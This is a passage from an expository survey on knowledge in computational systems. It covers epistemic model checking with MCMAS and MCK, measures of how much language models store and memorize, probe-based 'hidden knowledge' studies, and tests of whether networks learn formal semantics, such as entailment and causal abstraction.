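When a knowledge claim fails, the program can also produce a counterexample. For K(B is locked) in LLL, it could return LOL, where the display is the same but B is open. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two states, without trusting the program. A positive result is harder to confirm by hand because it covers every state. It is also only a result about the model, so if the designer describes a faulty sensor as perfect, the program will still find that the sensor knows when A is locked.

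MCMAS is an open-source model checker distributed by Imperial College London. In one of its standard examples, a sender transmits a bit over a channel that may lose messages but can't alter them. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, and the receiver keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. When a formula has one K inside another, MCMAS evaluates the inner K first. It confirms that after receiving an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit.

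But the bit never becomes common knowledge, which would require both machines to know the bit, both to know that both know it, and so on without end. The receiver can't tell whether any of its acknowledgements has arrived, so it doesn't know that the sender knows that the receiver has the bit.

Common knowledge matters when one agent's action depends on what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rival spies at a dinner who all want some secret information, which is in an envelope on another table. They will behave discreetly if each knows where the information is but doesn't know that the others know too, but not if its location is common knowledge.

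### When there are too many states

Searching every state is easy with three doors, but each additional door doubles the number of states. This growth, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking. Programs such as MCMAS reduce the problem by storing whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees with identical branches merged and irrelevant tests removed. In an example with three variables, this shrinks a tree from 15 nodes to 5. The reduction can be enormous for larger systems, but it depends on the system's structure and on the order in which the diagram tests the variables.

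Lomuscio and colleagues tested MCMAS on a puzzle about cryptographers at a round table. The cryptographers want to know whether one of them or their employer paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid if one did. Each tosses a coin that only he and the neighbour on his right can see, and then announces whether the two coins he can see match. If he paid, he announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the cryptographers paid, and an even number means that the employer did.

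The model checker MCMAS verified that a cryptographer who hasn't paid ends up knowing either that nobody in the group paid, or that one of the others did, without knowing which one. This took 14 seconds for 60 cryptographers, even though the coins and the possible payers alone can combine in about 7 × 10¹⁹ ways. Another model checker, MCK, needed more than 13 hours for 20 cryptographers and didn't finish within a day for 30. In a model of a software procurement contract with about a million reachable states, MCMAS verified within seconds that a client who keeps to the contract knows that either the system is installed correctly or a penalty will apply.

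Model checking can also reveal that machines know something sooner than their designers thought. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) uses MCK to study computers that must all settle on the same value in the same round, although some may crash. In FloodSet, a textbook protocol, each computer repeatedly broadcasts all the values it has seen. If up to t computers may crash, the textbook rule is to decide after t + 1 rounds, because at least one round must have passed without a crash, so the survivors have all seen the same values.

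The computers can safely choose a value as soon as it is common knowledge among the working ones that some computer started with it. For three computers and up to two crashes, the textbook rule requires three rounds, but an analysis with MCK showed that two are enough. If at least two computers survive, at most one has crashed, so at least one of the two rounds had no crash. If only one survives, no other working computer can choose a different value.

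The running times show how quickly state explosion sets in:

| Computers | Crashes allowed | Time to check FloodSet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 seconds |
| 5 | 1 | 6.2 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 73 seconds |
| 6 | 2 | No result in 10 minutes |

When each computer also kept a count of the messages it had received in the latest round, the check for five computers no longer finished within 10 minutes. In early tests, some unfinished checks ran for as long as two days. Formulas about knowledge account for part of the difficulty. MCK couldn't check the knowledge condition for a more complex protocol within 10 minutes, even with three computers. A different method, which can't handle common knowledge, took about two minutes to check that five computers running this protocol behaved correctly.

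A result for six computers also doesn't establish anything about seven. Alpturer and colleagues used the small cases to find a general rule for when FloodSet can stop, then proved by hand that it holds for any number of computers and crashes. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers an experimental version of MCMAS for systems with an unlimited number of agents. A large neural network has far too many hidden states for this kind of search, so checking one requires other methods.

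## How is knowledge measured in a language model?

Researchers measure what a language model knows by asking it questions, training probes (small classifiers that predict a property from its hidden states), or estimating how many bits its parameters hold. The results are hard to compare, partly because philosophers don't agree on what knowledge is, even in people.

### Five accounts of knowing

At least five philosophical accounts of knowledge can serve as conditions on a language model. For the statement "Paris is the capital of France", they come to roughly this:

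| Knowledge as | What the model would need |
|---|---|
| True belief | It believes the statement, and the statement is true |
| Justified true belief | It also has good grounds for the belief |
| A basic state | It is in a state of knowing, which nobody can break down into belief plus something else |
| Intellectual virtue | Its true belief comes from dependable, truth-seeking ways of forming beliefs |
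| Successful use | Relying on the statement leads to correct predictions |

Crispin Sartwell has defended the view that true belief is enough for knowledge, Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, and Linda Zagzebski explains it in terms of intellectual virtue.

The usual test of a language model is to ask a question once and compare the answer with a reference. A correct answer shows that one output was true, but it is little evidence that the model has a belief. If the model says the capital of France is Paris, then says Lyon when the question is rephrased, it has no settled view. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which credits a model with knowing a fact only if it answers four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions. A test could also check what follows from the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David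 and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model that knows Paris is the capital of France should perhaps also know that Paris is in France, but leaves such checks out of its own definition.

These tests come close to measuring true belief, but they don't measure justification, which would require finding out where the answer came from. A model may have learned a true statement from a novel, or from a source that was right by accident, and lucky true beliefs of the kind Gettier described would pass every test covered so far. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces answers back to training data, makes the related criticism that researchers who use questions or probes rarely check what the model saw in training.

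The remaining accounts are further from current practice. There is no standard test for a basic state of knowing, and it is unclear what would count as truth-seeking in a network trained to predict text. Successful use of a fact is easier to test, by giving the model a task that depends on it. But a false statement can also lead to correct predictions, as in Newton's mechanics, so this account may count as knowledge some false statements that the others exclude.

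### Bits of fact per parameter

Another approach measures how much a model can store in total. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996). They made up large numbers of people, drew their attributes at random, wrote short biographies in English and trained models on these from scratch. Because they generated the facts themselves, they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained.

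In one dataset, a birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, so specifying it takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16.0 bits. The birth city (200 possibilities), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2) take another 31.6 bits. The city where the person works adds no bits, since the employer determines it. The total is 47.6 bits per person, plus the bits needed to specify which names are in the dataset.

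A trained model usually gets some of the facts wrong, so Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the smallest number of bits that any model would need to reproduce the facts as accurately as the trained model did. They divided this number by the model's parameter count, so a model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2. Sufficiently trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes, shapes and datasets. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters could hold the names and attributes of roughly 350,000 of these invented people.

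The models had learned more than the sentences themselves. The biographies varied in wording, and the models could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?"

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a language model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. To reach 2 bits per parameter, each fact must appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits after training does not lower capacity, but using 4 bits lowers it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

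The rest of the training data matters even more. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 appearances, it fell by a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned which text contained useful facts. So a parameter count alone doesn't show how many facts a model has stored.

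### Memorized strings

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unintended memorization, which is what a model retains about particular training examples, from generalization, which is what it has learned about the process that produced them. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have memorized the line or may be able to do the arithmetic, and the output alone doesn't show which.

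Their solution is to compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. Both assign probabilities to a string x, and a model that gives x probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If L_ref and L_trained are the two code lengths, then

memorized bits = L_ref(x) − min{L_ref(x), L_trained(x)}

Suppose a string takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 10 bits with the trained model. The trained model has then memorized 30 bits of it. If the trained model needed 45 bits, the smaller of the two numbers would be 40 and the measured memorization would be 0, so a poor prediction never counts as negative memorization. A reference model that can do arithmetic needs very few bits to encode the line about 2¹⁰⁰, so the trained model can have memorized very little of it.

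The formula also gives the amount of generalization. If the same string takes 100 bits without either model, the trained model saves 90 bits, of which 30 count as memorization and 60 as generalization. Morris and colleagues define these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, so they use code lengths as estimates. The split depends on the reference model, because a weaker one would need more bits for the string, and more of the 90 bits would then count as memorization.

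For real text, "How much do language models memorize?" used a larger model trained on much more data as its reference. To measure capacity, it trained models on random strings, where the true probabilities are known exactly and there is nothing to generalize. As GPT-style models were trained on more strings, the total number of bits they memorized levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. In the paper's table of small models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23.

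On real text, models at first memorized individual passages. Once the dataset held more information than they could store, they memorized less and relied more on patterns that also helped with new text. A rough calculation shows why larger models must do the same. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. It can store some passages in full only if it stores very little about most of the others. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average passage was in it. The largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so this prediction is an extrapolation.

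The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the information in the facts, although the model must also learn to extract it from varied English sentences and attach it to the right person. Morris and colleagues count every token of a random string, and the model only has to predict that same string. This probably accounts for much of the difference between the figures, but the two groups also used different training set-ups, and neither result isolates the cause.

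Neither figure measures how much true information a model has stored. The people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies are invented, so the birthdays the models learned aren't facts about anyone, and a random string is neither true nor false. If half the biographies had described real people but given the wrong birthdays, the models would have needed just as many bits to store them. "Bits of knowledge" in this sense therefore need not meet the usual requirement that what is known must be true.

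### Estimating a model's size from its answers

Companies usually don't disclose how many parameters their closed models have. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tries to estimate the number from the facts a model can recall. (These "probes" are questions, not classifiers trained on hidden states.) The method assumes that reasoning can become more efficient, so a small new model may reason as well as a large old one, but that a model has to store arbitrary facts. For example, even a model that reasons well can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened, and if the year could be any from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits.

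Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A language model wrote most of the easier questions, but it was bad at writing hard ones because it could only use facts it had learned. Li used databases for the harder tiers. Some questions ask what year an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper title, so that a plausible guess at the field isn't enough.

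Li estimates the size of a closed model from its accuracy, using a trend across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. In these models, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.910, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In principle, the facts a model recalls also set a minimum for its size, but here that minimum is too low to be useful. The 1,400 facts, at 9 bits each, come to 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

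Li left out each model of known size in turn and estimated its size from the others. Of these estimates, 72% were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters probably has between about 330 billion and 3 trillion. This method is less precise than the usual one, which infers size from a model's price and speed. Models that often refuse to answer score lower than their knowledge warrants, so Li reports only a lower bound on their size.

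Li dropped a question as ambiguous if a more capable reference model got it wrong and a less capable one got it right. This filter also favours questions on which accuracy rises with capability, so the fit might be looser on an unfiltered set.

The comparison over time may be more informative than the size estimates. The earlier "Densing Law" proposes that models' capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, newer models reason better than older ones of the same size, but their recall of obscure facts has not noticeably improved.

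Unlike the counts of bits, Li's score depends on truth, because only correct answers earn points. But models also retain errors, so a consistent answer can be a stored mistake. Li found that related models tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, often enough to help identify which models share an origin.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

These totals don't show whether a model knows a particular fact. One answer is poor evidence for that, because the model might have chosen differently on another try. Gekhman and colleagues therefore look at how it scores a whole range of possible answers. For a question q, they form every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer b, and define

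K = (number of pairs in which a scores higher than b) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building is. There are two correct answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| New York City (correct) | 0.9 |
| Chicago | 0.7 |
| NYC (correct) | 0.6 |
| Boston | 0.3 |
| Philadelphia | 0.1 |

"New York City" ranks above all three wrong answers and "NYC" ranks above two, so K = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0 because "Chicago" outranks "NYC". The full definition also averages K over all ways of wording the question.

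Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may also use the model's hidden states. If an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

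The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers from each model and generated one more by choosing the most likely token at each step. They used another language model to judge which answers were correct, and added the reference answer if the model hadn't generated it. Because this took so much computing, they used only one wording of each question.

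The internal score comes from a trained linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it to a probability that the answer is correct. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher K than any external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. So how much knowledge appears to be hidden in a model varies a great deal, even among models of similar size.

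One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by their probability of being generated put three pairs in the right order (K = 0.375). Asking the model whether each answer was true put five in the right order (0.625), and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

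In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the reference answer to have a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows these answers perfectly, which is a little strong because K* measures only how the answers are ranked. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the right answer, "Volvo Buses", first but gave it a score of 0.465, which means it rated the answer more likely wrong than right.

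Using this knowledge is difficult. Picking the answer with the highest probe score out of the 1,000 that each model had generated raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the list would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the reference answer.

### Could the knowledge be in the probe?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might supply some of the knowledge it seems to find. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions and made sure that these did not give away the test answers. A linear classifier that has never seen who makes the Volvo B58 is very unlikely to have stored that fact. They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly by itself, so that it would learn to read information already in the model. Because the probe had to rank answers to the same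 question, it couldn't succeed just by detecting which questions were difficult for the model.

This is a good reply to the worry that the probe has memorized facts, but it doesn't rule out that the probe has learned what correct answers usually look like, for example that full company names are more often right than short ones. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found this kind of problem when they asked models to write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without a probe.

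They then designed a task with fewer such clues and used it to test a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model output "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe on its hidden states scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones in 96% of comparisons, on types of argument the probe had not been trained on.

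Most of this information had reached the model's output. Before it answers, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token. Even without a probe, the difference between the "YES" and "NO" logits was higher for valid conclusions in 89% of comparisons. But the "YES" logit was always the higher of the two, so the model always said "YES". When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off between the two answers, using a single number fitted on other arguments, accuracy rose to 81%. In larger models the probe had almost no advantage over the logits. Its score was 0.076 higher than theirs in this model, but only 0.008 higher in a model with 8 billion parameters.

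This makes hidden knowledge seem much less hidden, but it doesn't explain the 40% gap, because K compares the order of the answers to a question, and moving a cut-off doesn't change that order. The tasks also differ, since one involves checking an argument and the other recalling who published a record. Villuri and colleagues do show that a probe should beat both the best use of the output and a reading of the visible text before anyone credits the model with hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues partly met this standard by including the "True" score, which did better than their other external scores and accounts for the small gap in Llama.

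*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap. Linear probes on the models' hidden states consistently picked the right option more often than the models did. But probe results may be fragile. According to *GRADE* (2026), adding information that doesn't help answer a question can still change the hidden states a lot, which makes methods that rely on them vulnerable.

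Even a reliable probe shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information. Villuri and colleagues define a model's knowledge this way, as usable information with linear predictors as the permitted family. The definition is clear and easy to test, but it doesn't require the model itself to use the information.

### Recall in stronger models

Outside researchers can't train probes on closed models such as GPT-5 because the hidden states aren't public. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, therefore looked for a similar gap using only questions and answers. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct.

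In one approach, a model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks in which it sees the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. In one task it must continue the text, and in the other it must answer a question about what comes next. To know the fact, the model must answer all four questions about it correctly without that text. For the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

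GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could first generate intermediate reasoning ("thinking"), they still failed to recall 11 to 12%. Smaller models had encoded fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

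Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two encoding tasks for 99% of the facts, but all four questions for only 66%. Its results would look much like GPT-5's, even though it had no special difficulty with recall.

Other results still suggest that the difficulty is real. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly as many facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages as from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the less visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the popular ones. GPT-5 did better on direct questions than on reverse ones (82.9% against 74%). When the questions were multiple-choice, no model found the reverse versions harder, so the models could recognize answers they failed to produce. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts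 that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but no more than about 20% of those they hadn't encoded.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may often bring out knowledge that looked buried in the hidden states. Their study shows that stronger models can still fail to state a fact that they reproduce in another setting. It doesn't replicate the 40% gap, because it measured something else.

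Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that the failure often occurs at the start of the answer. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. When a model had answered wrongly, they supplied the first token of the right answer and let it continue. Excluding one-token answers, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

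A model might also guess the rest of the answer using the first token as a hint. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones that suggested the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, which is some evidence that they could distinguish them from the wrong ones. But when the researchers tested different first characters without using the reference answer, accuracy hardly improved, because the models still ranked their own wrong beginnings higher.

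## Do neural networks carry the meanings that formal semantics assigns?

Most tests of a language model's knowledge check one fact at a time, but a formal semantics also specifies how statements are related. It is compositional, so a fixed rule determines the meaning of "A is locked and B is locked" from the meanings of its parts. It is exact, because every sentence is either true or false in each world. It is also closed under consequence, so in any world where the premises are true, whatever follows from them is true too. A language model's basic training rewards only good predictions of text, and nothing in it prevents the model from rating "A and B are locked" as likely and "B is locked" as unlikely.

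A network might still acquire something close to a formal semantics. Some researchers have tried to prove what a system can learn about meaning from text alone. Others change the numbers inside trained networks and check whether the effects match a formal model's predictions.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They call the text "form" and define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language. Words also have a conventional meaning that stays the same across contexts, and this too must connect to the world, for example through a way to test sentences for truth. Text contains only one side of these relations, so in their view no learner can recover the other side from it.

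They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who type messages to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with praise because it does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. When she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

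They also give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run. They write that it would be unfair to ask this model to execute a program. The unfairness is their point, because someone who knows what Java programs mean can execute them.

Bender and Koller thought that more text would not help because people constantly form new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This prediction about performance has not held up well. When they put the question about the bear to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", but current models give sensible advice. One can still maintain that a model does not connect the word "bear" to actual bears, but this is no longer a claim about which questions it will fail to answer.

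Bender and Koller also exempt some systems from their argument, namely those that learn from text paired with pictures, or from sentences that people have labelled as following from one another. Many current models receive some training beyond predicting text, so the argument applies to them only in part. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues found no definitive reason to think that such models could never understand language, but they didn't think it obvious that the models could.

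### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller discuss a gap in their Java example. Programmers write tests that state what code should produce, such as an assertion that x equals 3 just after x is set to 3. Most of these assertions are true, so they give indirect evidence of what the code means. Bender and Koller accept this but reply that a learner must already be able to recognize and interpret the tests.

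Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from unlimited assertions. Their learner can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always receives the right answer. It must then produce a representation of each expression, so that a second program, using only the representations and no queries, can determine whether two expressions are equal in any context where both are allowed.

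The learner succeeds if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic without variables. To represent "2 + 2", the learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, queries whether each equals "2 + 2", and stores the position of the first one that does. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches "2 + 2" itself. The expression "3 + 1" gets the same position, so the second program only has to compare the two positions.

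Learning meanings may be impossible when a language has variables, whose values depend on the context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which a short program prints whether a number n is less than M. The program gives n, but M is a secret number that differs from one language to the next and can be infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether "n < M" equals "True" for n = 1, 5 and 100, and gets a yes each time. M could be 101 or infinite, and the learner forms the same representations in both cases because the evidence is the same. But for n = 101 the comparison is false in the first language and true in the second, so those representations can't be correct for both. Asking more questions only raises the number at which this problem occurs.

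This proof applies to any learner that has only the same answers, including a person, so it doesn't depend on a weakness of neural networks. It also requires the learner to be right in every context, however large the numbers. If n has a known upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect them to be harder to learn than code.

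The positive result also gives only the structure of a semantics, without its link to the world. The learner recovers which expressions are equal, and an extension of the theorem covers other relations between expressions, but the position of a string in a list doesn't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts.

### Entailment from the habits of speakers

Ordinary text rarely states that two expressions are equal. But people choose what to say partly based on what they believe and what their listener already knows, so the sentences that occur together may reveal which sentences follow from others. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*.

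They start with a very simple speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences he believes to be true. Suppose there are two doors, and his only options are "A and B are locked", "A is locked", "B is locked" and stopping, which is always allowed. The four possible beliefs about the doors are equally common among speakers:

| Speaker believes | Options | Chance of each option |
|---|---|---|
| Both are locked | All four | 1/4 |
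| Only A is locked | "A is locked", stop | 1/2 |
| Only B is locked | "B is locked", stop | 1/2 |
| Neither is locked | Stop | 1 |

Only a speaker who believes both doors are locked will start with "A and B are locked". The probability that a speaker says this and then "A is locked" is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, the same as the probability that he says "A and B are locked" twice. The probabilities differ when the first sentence is "A is locked". The probability that a speaker says this and then "A and B are locked" is 1/64, but the probability that he says "A is locked" twice is 5/64, because speakers who believe that only A is locked can also do so.

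For speakers of this kind, x entails y exactly when p(x, y) = p(x, x). If y is true whenever x is, a speaker who has said x can always add y, just as he can always repeat x. Someone who knew the exact probabilities could therefore work out the entailments without observing what the sentences describe.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore consider speakers who follow the principles of conversation described by Paul Grice, and balance how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. For these speakers the test becomes

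p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, adding y after x is exactly as pointless as repeating y, so the two ratios are equal.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the language model has learned the true probabilities perfectly. It also assumes that listeners take in everything they are told, so redundant sentences give them no new information, and that the effort of saying several sentences is the sum of the effort for each. Speakers must believe what they say, but it need not be true. The test would therefore work just as well on text full of sincere falsehoods, and it would recover which sentences follow from others without showing which are true.

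The equation is also less reliable than the theorem states. It holds whenever x entails y, but according to an erratum, it can also hold when y nearly contradicts x, so that the two are rarely true together.

Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences takes too much data. Merrill and colleagues calculated that sentences of four words would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and sentences of ten words would require about 10¹⁷. A language model might need less data because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. In a simulation with three worlds and seven possible utterances, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated entailed pairs from others better than counting did. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that neural models would manage this for English, because the test depends on the probability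 of saying y twice in a row. People seldom do this, so training does little to make a model's estimate of that probability accurate.

### The test on real models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They took logarithms to turn the equation into a score:

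log p(x, y) − log p(x, stop) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, stop)

The theory predicts a score near 0 when x entails y and a higher one when it doesn't. On four large collections of sentence pairs, the entailed pairs instead had higher scores. The score still distinguished the two groups better than chance and better than a comparison based on sentence length. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversal more clearly. The predicted direction worked better on sentences built to test "and" and "or", and sentences about numbers mostly followed it too.

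The likely cause is the assumption that people avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for redundant sentences, meaning ones that followed logically from the five before them. After they removed mistakes by hand, these made up 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source. By a rough calculation, speakers who fit the theory would produce them in at most about 0.005% of sentences. Some of the redundant sentences they found repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained that his beer had come with a lemon and not an orange. Others summed up a description or drew the conclusion of an argument.

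Repetition for inattentive listeners doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because a version of the test that corrects for such repetition also came out reversed. Merrill and colleagues think a more promising account is that speakers often explain things, since a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in and so encourages the speaker to state it. But this account doesn't yet predict which constructions will follow which direction. They also can't rule out that the models systematically misjudge the probabilities.

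These models, which are now old, had clearly picked up something related to entailment. The theorem implied more than a correlation, because it gave a reason to read one particular equation as entailment, but that reason failed when the sign came out reversed. Anyone who wants to use the reversed score must first learn from labelled examples which sign indicates entailment for the kind of sentence in question, so the meanings no longer come from text alone.

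### Changing the inside of a network

The probabilities a network assigns to sentences describe only its outputs. Causal abstraction is more direct because it looks for a formal model in the network's hidden states. Unlike a probe, it also tests whether the network uses the information in those states. A network implements a formal model if changing the relevant part of a hidden state has the same effect on the network's output as changing the corresponding variable has on the model's output.

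Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example that works well with doors. The formal model has four inputs, the states of doors 1 to 4, with 1 for locked and 0 for open. It computes two intermediate variables and an answer:

- P is true if doors 1 and 2 are in the same state.
- Q is true if doors 3 and 4 are in the same state.
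- The answer is true if P and Q are both true or both false.

The network has no variable called P. Its first layer computes four numbers from the inputs x₁ to x₄:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Later layers combine these into an output that is 0 when the answer is true and positive when it is false. The proposed translation is that P is true when h₁ = h₂ and Q is true when h₃ = h₄. One can test it as follows:

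1. Run the network on doors 1, 1, 1, 0. The first layer gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so P is true, Q is false and the answer is false.
2. Run it on another input in which doors 1 and 2 differ, such as 1, 0, 1, 1. Now h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0, so P is false.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with 1 and 0 from the second. The first layer is now (1, 0, 1, 0).
4. Work out what the formal model predicts. With P changed to false and Q still false, the answer should be true, so the network's output should change to 0.

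This procedure is called an interchange intervention. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs and for changes to P, Q or both, the formal model is an abstraction of the network. In symbols, with L for the network and H for the formal model,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network, ω translates it into a change to the formal model, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the formal model. Running the changed network and translating its state must give the same result as translating the change and running the formal model with it.

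This comes much closer than a probe to what a semantics requires, because the network has to combine P and Q by the rule that the formal model specifies. But in larger networks, information about one variable is usually spread over many numbers that also contribute to other variables. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the hidden state into new coordinates. They overwrite some of these coordinates, transform back and let the network continue. A program searches for a map that makes the network respond as the formal model predicts, and the score is the share of new examples on which the prediction is correct.

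### If any network fits any algorithm

The search usually considers only linear maps, which amount to rotating or reflecting the hidden state. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the definition is almost empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task:

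- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

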